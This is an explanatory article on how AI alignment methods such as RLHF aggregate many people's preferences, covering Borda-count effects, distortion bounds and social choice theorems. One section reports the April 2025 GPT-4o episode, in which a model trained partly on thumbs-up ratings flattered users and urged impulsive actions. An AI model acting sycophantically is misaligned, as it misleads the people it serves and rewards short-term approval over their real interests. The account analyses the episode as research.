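# Scaling AI alignment from one user to billions, and whose preferences count

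## What does it mean to align an AI with one person, and why does the number of people matter?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify which people. Most of the technical literature studies the smallest case, in which one agent (a system that acts in pursuit of a goal) acts for one principal (the person or body whose goals it should serve). In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research plan for building agents that behave as their user intends. They leave aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade one user's preferences against another's, which they call the "preference payload". They argue that their method should work with any answer to these questions, provided somebody supplies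 enough feedback.

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). DoNews, a Chinese technology site relaying a Bloomberg report, adds in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) that more than 100 million of them pay, and that the weekly total in February was a little over 900 million. Many more people encounter AI without opening a chatbot. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Google's AI search summaries reach over two billion people a month. All these counts exclude bystanders, people whom an agent affects but who are not its users, such as a landlord who receives an email that someone's assistant wrote.

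### The assistance game

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized the one-person case as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a machine play the game and receive the same reward at each step, R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state of the world, h and m are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Because the two share a reward, the machine can gain by asking a question or accepting a correction before it takes an action with serious consequences.

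The robot can learn from watching a person only if it has a model of how wants lead to choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person approaches always choosing the best option.

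Suppose an agent that books trains thinks its principal is equally likely to care about price or speed. If the ticket she prefers is worth two units more to her than the other, and β is 1, she buys it about 88% of the time. After she buys the cheaper ticket once, the agent assigns 88% probability to price, and after she does so twice, 98%. Now suppose two people share the account, one who always buys the cheaper ticket and one who always buys the faster one. After one purchase each, the agent is back at 50%, even though both people have clear preferences.

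The mathematics contains only one θ, and no single value of θ describes both travellers. A designer could add a second θ, but would then have to decide how the reward depends on both, which the two-player game doesn't specify.

Aligning an AI with even one person is difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from Boltzmann rationality in systematic ways, such as responding to how a choice is framed and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. They also draw on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann to raise a deeper problem, which is that behaviour alone cannot rule out perverse interpretations of what a person wants. Someone who pursues a goal fairly well can behave identically to someone who pursues the opposite goal very badly.

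### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Chatbot developers mostly use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has already learned to produce text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person, called a labeller, picks the better one. Labellers repeat this for many requests.

The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score r. It adjusts the scores until they make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, under this formula:

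P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(a)-r(b))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It is also Boltzmann rationality with only two options. With β at 1, the chance of choosing a is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives the line above. The chance depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option is chosen half the time. If a scores 1 higher than b, it is chosen 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 higher, 95%.

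In the last step, the developer trains the language model through trial and error, called reinforcement learning, to write answers that score highly. The developer usually also penalizes the model for writing text too different from the original model's, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the labellers saw.

Leike and colleagues divide the work into learning what to achieve and then learning how to achieve it. This is practical because the reward model rates the system's attempts in the person's place, so nobody has to rate every one. The approach relies on their explicit assumptions that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, a user who could never write a good legal brief may still be able to tell which of two is better.

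The function r represents a single set of preferences because its inputs are a request and an answer, not the identity of the person judging. Suppose that 70 of 100 labellers firmly prefer answer a and 30 firmly prefer answer b. The best-fitting gap in r between the two answers is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. One wavering labeller who picks a seven times in ten would produce the same gap. The formula therefore represents a settled disagreement between people in the same way as one person's hesitation, and the training that follows pushes the system towards a in both cases.

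This matters in practice because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, researchers designed RLHF for a single human, but developers almost always apply it to data from many labellers, a practice that later work showed is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The labellers are also not the users. The OpenAI researchers who brought RLHF to large language models accurately described their target as the "stated preferences of a specific group of people".

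Averaging away labellers' disagreement is partly defensible. Labellers often answer a narrower question than "which do you like?", such as whether an answer follows the instructions or contains falsehoods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these goodness-of-a-kind judgements, and think RLHF works best as a way of teaching a system the standards behind them. If everyone is applying the same standard, some of their disagreement is error, and averaging it away is reasonable. This defence is weaker when people hold different standards, for example about whether a joke is offensive.

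### From one principal to many

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate two ideas that are often both called alignment. Under preference matching, an agent with one principal should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Preference aggregation extends this to many principals, whose combined preferences the agent should satisfy as fully as possible. Matching is, at least in principle, a question of accuracy, because the agent can be right or wrong about what the person wants. With aggregation, somebody has to choose how to combine the preferences and how much each person counts before anyone can judge whether the agent has got the combined preferences right.

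They reject both ideas as complete accounts. A person's preferences change, sometimes because of the system trying to satisfy them, and many depend on other people's preferences. An assistant that serves someone for twenty years must decide how much weight to give her past preferences, her present ones and those she may come to have, so aligning with even one person involves a small problem of aggregation. They propose aligning a system with standards suited to its role instead. On this view, a good assistant respects its user's values and also refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. They want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate those standards, so the number of people still matters.

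*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between them is what economists call externalities, or effects on people whose interests the decision-maker does not count.

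They give two examples. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It does so, and political polarisation rises steeply. Mark learns of this and changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what he asked.

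Ted needs better engineering. From Mark's point of view there is nothing to fix, so Korinek and Balwit look to outside pressure from social norms, laws, markets and the design of the technology itself. They borrow an ideal from welfare economics, a function that scores outcomes by the welfare of everyone in them, but concede that it is unattainable in practice. Society can then only partially order outcomes, ranking some above others and leaving many pairs unranked.

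Their distinction differs from the one between matching and aggregation. Mark's system has one principal and many bystanders. Adding principals does not by itself make a system account for bystanders, since it could combine all its users' wishes without error and still harm everyone else. Korinek and Balwit also use the single term "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, though they acknowledge that these may be different parties. With a commercial chatbot they are different, since a company trains it and sets its limits, and a user tells it what to do.

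### One or many people, one or many systems

The number of AI systems can grow as well as the number of people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats the use of AI as delegation and sorts the cases into a grid by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, naming the humans first.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
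| **One person** | Single/single: a user and an assistant | Single/multi: a user directing a team of agents |
| **Many people** | Multi/single: a household or a public sharing one system | Multi/multi: many users whose agents meet one another |

A "person" in this grid can be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as a single human. They say it is an open research question when this condition holds.

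The assistance game and RLHF both belong in the top left cell, but Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful system is unlikely to stay there. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. They can also make money by selling copies, while rival groups that have seen what is possible build their own. Critch and Krueger were writing about systems powerful enough to endanger humanity, but the same change has already happened with ordinary assistants, as several companies sell similar products to very large numbers of people.

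Researchers may still have been right to begin with one person. Critch and Krueger suggest that the field likely focused there because getting an AI system to do what even a single human wants is hard in many domains. On an optimistic view, people who had solved that problem could manage the rest through ordinary politics, much as governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. For the pessimistic view, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from trading algorithms that competing parties were running at the same time. They don't claim to know which view is right, and they recommend preparing in advance for a world with many people and many AI systems. Critch has since argued more directly that the outcome may not be good for everyone even if each agent is well aligned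 with its own user.

### Three routes from one person to many

The most familiar approach is pooling, which treats feedback from many people as if it came from one. A developer gathers judgements from labellers or users, fits one reward model to all the judgements, and trains one system that everybody uses. The code for the one-person method needs hardly any change.

Another approach is to give each person their own agent. An agent tied to one user's wishes or feedback can be called a user-coupled agent, though the term is not established. Companies already sell such agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots assistants, which had required a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases within the accounts the user lets them access. Their competitors include Meta's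 Muse and a product from the startup Instinct. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises assistants that "learn what matters to you".

Under system-aware optimisation, an agent chooses actions by how they affect everyone, including its user, whether directly or through other agents. An agent looking for a restaurant table, for example, might hold four bookings until its user decides. A system-aware agent would consider the diners who can't get those tables, and the thousands of other assistants that may be doing the same. This would build some of what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment into the agent itself.

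### Private outputs and shared outcomes

How much any of these routes has to accomplish depends on what people disagree about. Sometimes they disagree about private outputs. If one user likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, a chatbot can give each what they prefer without affecting the other. Doing this for a billion users would be laborious, but it would still be the problem of aligning an AI with one person, repeated for each user.

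A shared outcome is different because everyone gets the same one. A town either builds a road across the common or keeps the common. A housing market has one set of prices for buyers and sellers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe person A, who finds a mask inconvenient, and person B, who will fall severely ill if A doesn't wear one. No personal setting can satisfy both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it intuitive that B's wish to stay well should weigh more than A's wish for comfort, and add that any such comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory does not supply.

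Everyday tasks often involve both private outputs and shared outcomes. OpenAI advertises that a dot can watch for apartments that suit its user's budget and tastes. The list is a private output, and two users can have different lists. But an apartment is a shared outcome, so if it is on both lists, one user will be disappointed. OpenAI also advertises using a dot to rearrange shifts at a volunteer event, where the volunteers have their own plans and may never have dealt with the dot.

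A developer also can't always tell the two apart by inspecting a single output. Each person on Mark's social network sees a personalised feed and may be content with it. The polarisation comes from the combined effect of all the feeds, and it also affects people who never opened an account.

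## What happens when everyone's feedback is pooled into one signal?

A developer that fits one reward model to comparisons from people who disagree combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody there has thought about which one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training does this by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the number of options a voter ranks below it, averaged over voters.

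### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. At the best fit, an option's predicted win rates, added up over all its rivals, equal the sum of its actual win rates. A higher score means more predicted wins, so an option that won more comparisons overall gets a higher score, regardless of which rivals it beat.

In a hypothetical case with three answers, sixty per cent of users rank A over B over C, and the other forty per cent rank B over C over A. The table shows how much each group values each answer.

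| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Borda score | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A ranks above two other options for 60% of users and above none for the other 40%, so its Borda score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B ranks above one option for the 60% and above two for the 40%, so its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Pooled training therefore picks B, even though a majority prefers A and A is worth far more on average.

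If labellers always choose the answer they rank higher and see every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A. The fitted model then predicts that B will beat A in 58% of comparisons, but B actually wins 40%. The error comes from including C, which no labeller ranks first. B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, and fitting one set of scores to all these results overrates B.

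Pooling puts B first even though the majority in each of the three pairs favours the answer with the higher average utility, so the result doesn't come from a majority overriding a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a similar example to prove that this can happen. They also imagine a case where the majority's preferences do cause the problem. A company's chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its customers are well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users get a slightly better service, but students who need the grant may not find out how they could afford college.

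The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs that the developer picks uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any score to any answer. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, and both the choice of pairs and the limits on the reward function can change the result.

Pooling ranks answers by average utility when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. Labellers who apply one standard with occasional slips roughly meet this condition. Pooling can misrank answers when one of them matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others.

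One can also argue that B is not the wrong choice. Nobody ranks it last, while A is the worst answer for 40% of users. Preferring A for its higher average utility depends on comparing one group's 10 with the other's 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Even a developer who wants to maximise average utility can't always tell from people's comparisons which answer does so. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so b is better on average. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so b is worse. Half the people in each population pick b, so no training method can tell the populations apart from their choices.

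Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with a score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B.

Disagreement in the data can also come from the instructions labellers receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had a language model relabel half of it, so that a reward model couldn't guess from the request which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs, each with a safe answer and a harmful answer to a prompt designed to trick a chatbot. A reward model that learned only from the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for one that learned from both kinds of label pooled together.

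Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wider range where labels conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the figure to 13.4%, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This settles conflicts cautiously, but a developer still has to decide whether caution is the right policy.

### How much average utility pooling can cost

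Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility users can lose when their feedback is pooled. They define a training method's distortion as the average utility of the best permitted model divided by that of the model the method produces, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A perfect method has a distortion of 1, while a distortion of 4 means that users could end up with a quarter of the average utility they might have had.

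In this setting, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to Boltzmann rationality, where β sets how reliably they pick the one they value more. A user picks an answer valued at 1 over an answer valued at 0 about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 99% of the time when β is 5. The results below are for large β and unlimited comparisons.

| Training method | Model may move any distance from the original | Model must stay near the original |
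|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and about β²/4 | At least exponential in β; unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The RLHF row also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any other permitted model's answers.

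How serious this is depends on β. The exact value for Nash learning is (β/2) × (1+exp(-β))/(1-exp(-β)), which is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. If the model can move freely, the upper bound for RLHF is the square of this value, or 1.17 and 6.4 respectively. In that setting, pooling therefore does little harm to average utility if β is low, meaning people's choices are noisy, but can do a lot if they choose almost deterministically.

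Some loss is unavoidable because strong preferences have less than proportional effects on choices. Suppose β = 5 and just under 5% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from any other answer, while everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.02 from any other answer. The small group's preference is fifty times as strong, but it moves their choices only about twenty times as far from an even split. The two groups' choices therefore cancel out, and every answer wins half its comparisons. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can discover that a has two and a half times the average utility of the others.

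RLHF does much worse when developers limit how far the model can move from the original, as they usually do. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer c, which the original model almost never writes, so the scores of the other answers, a and b, depend on how each fares against c. A tiny group that loves b gives it enough wins over c to score above a, although nearly everyone else mildly prefers a to b. The limit prevents training from moving the model to c, so training moves it to b.

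This example requires a large mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform without one. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, fits Bradley-Terry scores to votes from users with very different tasks. The model at the top could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one further down.

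### When nobody records who gave the feedback

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) considers users of different types, each type with its own reward function, when the training data don't record each user's type. The paper treats the average reward across users as the natural target, since any other weighting would count some people more than others. It proves that anonymous comparisons are not enough to reliably learn even how answers rank by average reward. This holds for any continuous model of how people choose, including Bradley-Terry.

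The ranking that pooled training produces depends on which answers the developer shows people, even with unlimited data. In the example with A, B and C, B ranks first because it easily beats C. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers labellers see, pooled training would rank A first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

To estimate how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, and calculated Borda scores for different mixes of options. Changing the mix altered the ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the winner for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These figures are only a rough guide to real training data, because the respondents answered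 survey questions rather than comparing chatbot answers.

Pooling can also favour answers that hardly anyone feels strongly about. Suppose a third of users badly want long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third want short ones just as badly, and a third slightly prefer medium (worth 1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, but medium has the highest Borda score, so DPO picks it.

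If a developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, it can estimate how much people disagree about two answers and adjust the training formula, but this correction is only approximate. If someone of every type judges every pair of answers, the developer can learn the average reward exactly by training only on the pairs where they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds that a person picks answer a over answer b are exp(r(a)-r(b)), where r is the reward that person assigns to an answer. Multiplying the odds for all the types adds up the reward gaps in the exponent, so the odds of everyone picking a, as against everyone picking b, depend only on the average gap.

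Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any formula that trains the language model directly on such labels and is guaranteed to find the best model must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs must either accept an approximation or train a separate reward model for each type and average them, which costs more.

In a test on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the unanimous method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The test used three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The improvement is modest, and disagreements about length are much simpler than disagreements about politics or religion.

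### How the training loss selects a voting rule

The Borda result follows from the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to minimise. A different loss can produce a different voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes losses in general as implicit rules for aggregating preferences, which developers often adopt without examining them in that role.

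*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces losses designed to imitate two other voting rules. Copeland's rule scores each option by the number of rivals it beats by a majority, minus the number it loses to. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules put A first in the three-answer example. Under the standard loss, B gets a lot of credit for beating C 100% to 0. The Copeland-style loss levels off for large margins, so B gets little extra credit for the size of that win, and A comes first because it beats both B and C.

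Developers wouldn't need new data to switch voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the share of people who prefer each option in each pair is enough to calculate either a Borda or a Copeland ranking. A company could therefore learn those shares first and choose the rule afterwards. Any choice would still involve a tradeoff, because Arrow's theorem shows that no ranking rule can meet all of its fairness conditions when there are three or more options.

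The new losses come with weaker guarantees than the names of the rules suggest. An, Nakshbandi and Du's results describe the ideal end point of training with unlimited data, but don't show that training will reach it. One of their main proofs about the Copeland-style loss shows that it matches the majority's preference for a single pair. The standard loss also does this, and departs from majority rule only when it has to fit many pairs at once.

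If a reward model can give any answer any score, Borda count at least respects unanimity, so an answer that everyone prefers to another will score higher. Reward models that are limited in the scores they can give may violate even this principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study such models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. Ge and colleagues had already shown that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of a fixed size.

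A reward model trained on pooled feedback may get a small difference between answers wrong even though every voter agrees about it. Disagreement among voters stops the scores from growing very large, so the model fits common comparisons and those between very different answers at the expense of others. Hollender and Kraiczy can make linear models respect unanimous preferences by spreading the comparisons evenly over every kind of difference between answers and making all the differences equally large. The resulting ranking can still conflict with the majority's. Their proofs fix the size of the reward model and then construct a hard case for it, so they don't show how often large commercial reward models fail in this way.

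Making a reward model more flexible doesn't remove disagreement between people. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the data, the model would have to score A ln 2 higher than B, B ln 2 higher than C, and C ln 2 higher than A, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's error into a part that comes from failing to distinguish between answers and a part that comes from such conflicts. Finer distinctions reduce the first part but can expose more conflicts. On synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data and complete freedom over the scores, extra detail couldn't make the best fit worse, because the model could still assign the same scores,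 but the conflicts would remain.

### When several answers are acceptable

A comparison forces a labeller to prefer one answer even if both are fine. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Both years are reasonable answers, but a system that learns a single winner will give only one of them.

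In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on locally contentious subjects. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority approval. Picking a single winner also exaggerated the differences between answers. The answer in the first position won for 57 prompts and had majority approval for 79, while the answer in the third position won for only 14 but had majority approval for 73.

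The 79% figure adds little evidence that the losing answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The evidence for distinct viewpoints comes from the participants' written explanations. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide.

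Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and RLHF need not be as severe as picking one winner. A reward model can give two good answers nearly equal scores, and the usual penalty for moving far from the original model helps preserve some variety. But a slightly lower score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from one that is only a little less popular, and training pushes the system away from both.

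### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI used ratings from ordinary users to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. GPT-4o's training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

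OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the shift worse. The episode shows how a signal that is useful in moderation can do harm when other signals no longer balance it, though it doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings.

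The tests before release didn't stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later described this as the wrong call. The problem was partly that the trial relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-up will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

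A thumbs-up records what a user thought of an answer, usually within moments of reading it. It contains almost no information about whether the advice turned out well a month later, or how it affected the user's family or colleagues. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, acknowledged that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The episode is much weaker evidence about disagreement between users. OpenAI didn't report that some groups liked the update while others hated it, and its explanation doesn't depend on people wanting different things. Flattery could have earned better ratings than candour even if all of ChatGPT's users had identical tastes. Training a separate model on each person's ratings would leave the incentive to flatter in place.

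In response, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring democratic input, explaining that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Those measures could help with disagreement among users. To reduce sycophancy, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if trial users liked the model.

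## Can any rule combine preferences fairly?

The Borda count behind pooled training is one of many aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or objective. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century. Some of their best-known theorems show that no rule can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

### Arrow's theorem

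Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking even with only three voters, each of whom has consistent preferences. Suppose Ana ranks A over B over C, Ben ranks B over C over A, and Chen ranks C over A over B. Ana and Chen prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chen prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they can't be put in order.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options, including majority voting, can meet four conditions at once. The rule must always produce a group ranking, whatever people's individual rankings are. It must rank A above B if everyone does. Its ordering of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on their views of C. Finally, no single voter can determine the group ranking regardless of everyone else.

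The theorem applies to a reward model even though it is a neural network, because the model gives every answer a number and numbers always form a ranking. With unlimited data and complete freedom over scores, the model produces a Borda ranking, which respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must break the condition about C. This happened in the earlier example with a 60% majority, where B came first only because C was among the options.

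*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this failure that is likely with language models, because they can write the same answer in dozens of ways. Adding near-copies of one answer to the training comparisons can change the scores of the other answers, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard training has this weakness, and fixed it by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Their fix requires a measure of how similar two answers are, so a developer still has to decide which differences matter.

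Arrow's theorem has limits, because majority voting can't produce cycles if people's preferences have enough structure. For example, the only question might be how long an answer should be, with each person liking an answer less the further its length is from their ideal. In that case, no other length can beat the median person's ideal in a majority vote. Disagreements that mix length with tone and politics rarely have this structure.

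Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings alone. A rule could meet the natural equivalents of all Arrow's conditions by adding up how much each option is worth to each person, but this requires measuring worth on one scale common to everyone, and such a scale is difficult to find.

### Reasons to lie

A deployed system needs an answer more than a complete ranking. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately studied rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships.

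For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chen use a rule that picks the majority winner when there is one and otherwise picks A, which is Ben's last choice. If Ben pretends to rank C first, C beats both A and B by two votes to one, and Ben gets his second choice. Breaking the cycle in favour of B or C would instead give Chen or Ana, respectively, a reason to misreport their preferences.

The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps, and one labeller among thousands has little effect on a reward model. But reward learning creates its own incentive to exaggerate, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, in their model of RLHF, a labeller with a mild preference gains by choosing as if it were strong. An organised group of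 labellers could do this while always choosing the answer they prefer.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a rule from people's preferences over gambles. Suppose that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

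W = sum of w_i U_i

Here U_i is person i's utility and w_i is a fixed weight. This is the standard justification for judging outcomes by total or average utility, but it does not specify the weights.

Suppose Nadia and Omar share a house assistant that can set the heating to 18 or 21 degrees. Nadia's utility is 3 at 21 degrees and 0 at 18, while Omar's is 2 at 18 degrees and 0 at 21. If the assistant adds their utilities with equal weights, it chooses 21, by 3 to 2. Doubling Omar's utilities wouldn't change any choice he makes, including choices between gambles, so the new numbers describe him just as well. But with the new numbers, the assistant chooses 18, by 4 to 3.

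Somebody therefore has to decide how a unit of Omar's utility compares with a unit of Nadia's, and data about what each of them would choose can't settle it. One common convention scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. If Omar has a heart condition that heat makes worse, and Nadia dislikes wearing a jumper, this convention gives their preferences equal weight. Reward learning uses another convention, which measures utility by how consistently people choose, so someone who answers carefully gets larger numbers than someone who cares just as much but answers in a hurry.

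The economist Peter Diamond questioned Harsanyi's premises in 1967, objecting that a weighted sum leaves no room for fair procedures. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, many people think it is fairer to toss a coin than to just give it to one of them, but with equal weights the expected sum is the same either way.

The theorem also doesn't settle who belongs in the sum, and it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

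### The cost of agreeing first

People often disagree about facts as well as goals. Residents who expect different amounts of traffic from a new road might hope to talk until their estimates match. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes when N agents, human or artificial, must agree about M objectives. The agents agree when, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of each objective differ by at most ε.

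Nayebi's main lower bound for M objectives and N agents is on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits in the worst case, even if the agents are perfectly rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The proof appears in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Each agent holds a private number, and the objective depends on the sum. Any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to learn enough about each other's numbers, and there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. But adding up the bits for every pair overstates the communication needed, because one message can serve many pairs. Every agent could send a rounded version of its number to a coordinator, who would add them up and send back the sum. The number of bits would then grow only slightly faster than N,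 so this example supports a bound of the order of M × N, not M × N².

If each of a billion people sent 40 bits, their messages would total 5 gigabytes per objective, which fits on a phone. Ten bits for every pair of people would total more than 600 petabytes.

Nayebi also derives higher bounds for narrower kinds of communication. One covers agents who first build a shared set of starting beliefs through messages that each shift the odds by a limited amount. The communication these agents need also grows with the number of situations an objective depends on, which can be enormous for realistic tasks. Agreement is always possible in this framework, but the upper bound on communication for Nayebi's general procedure includes a term that rises with the seventh power of N.

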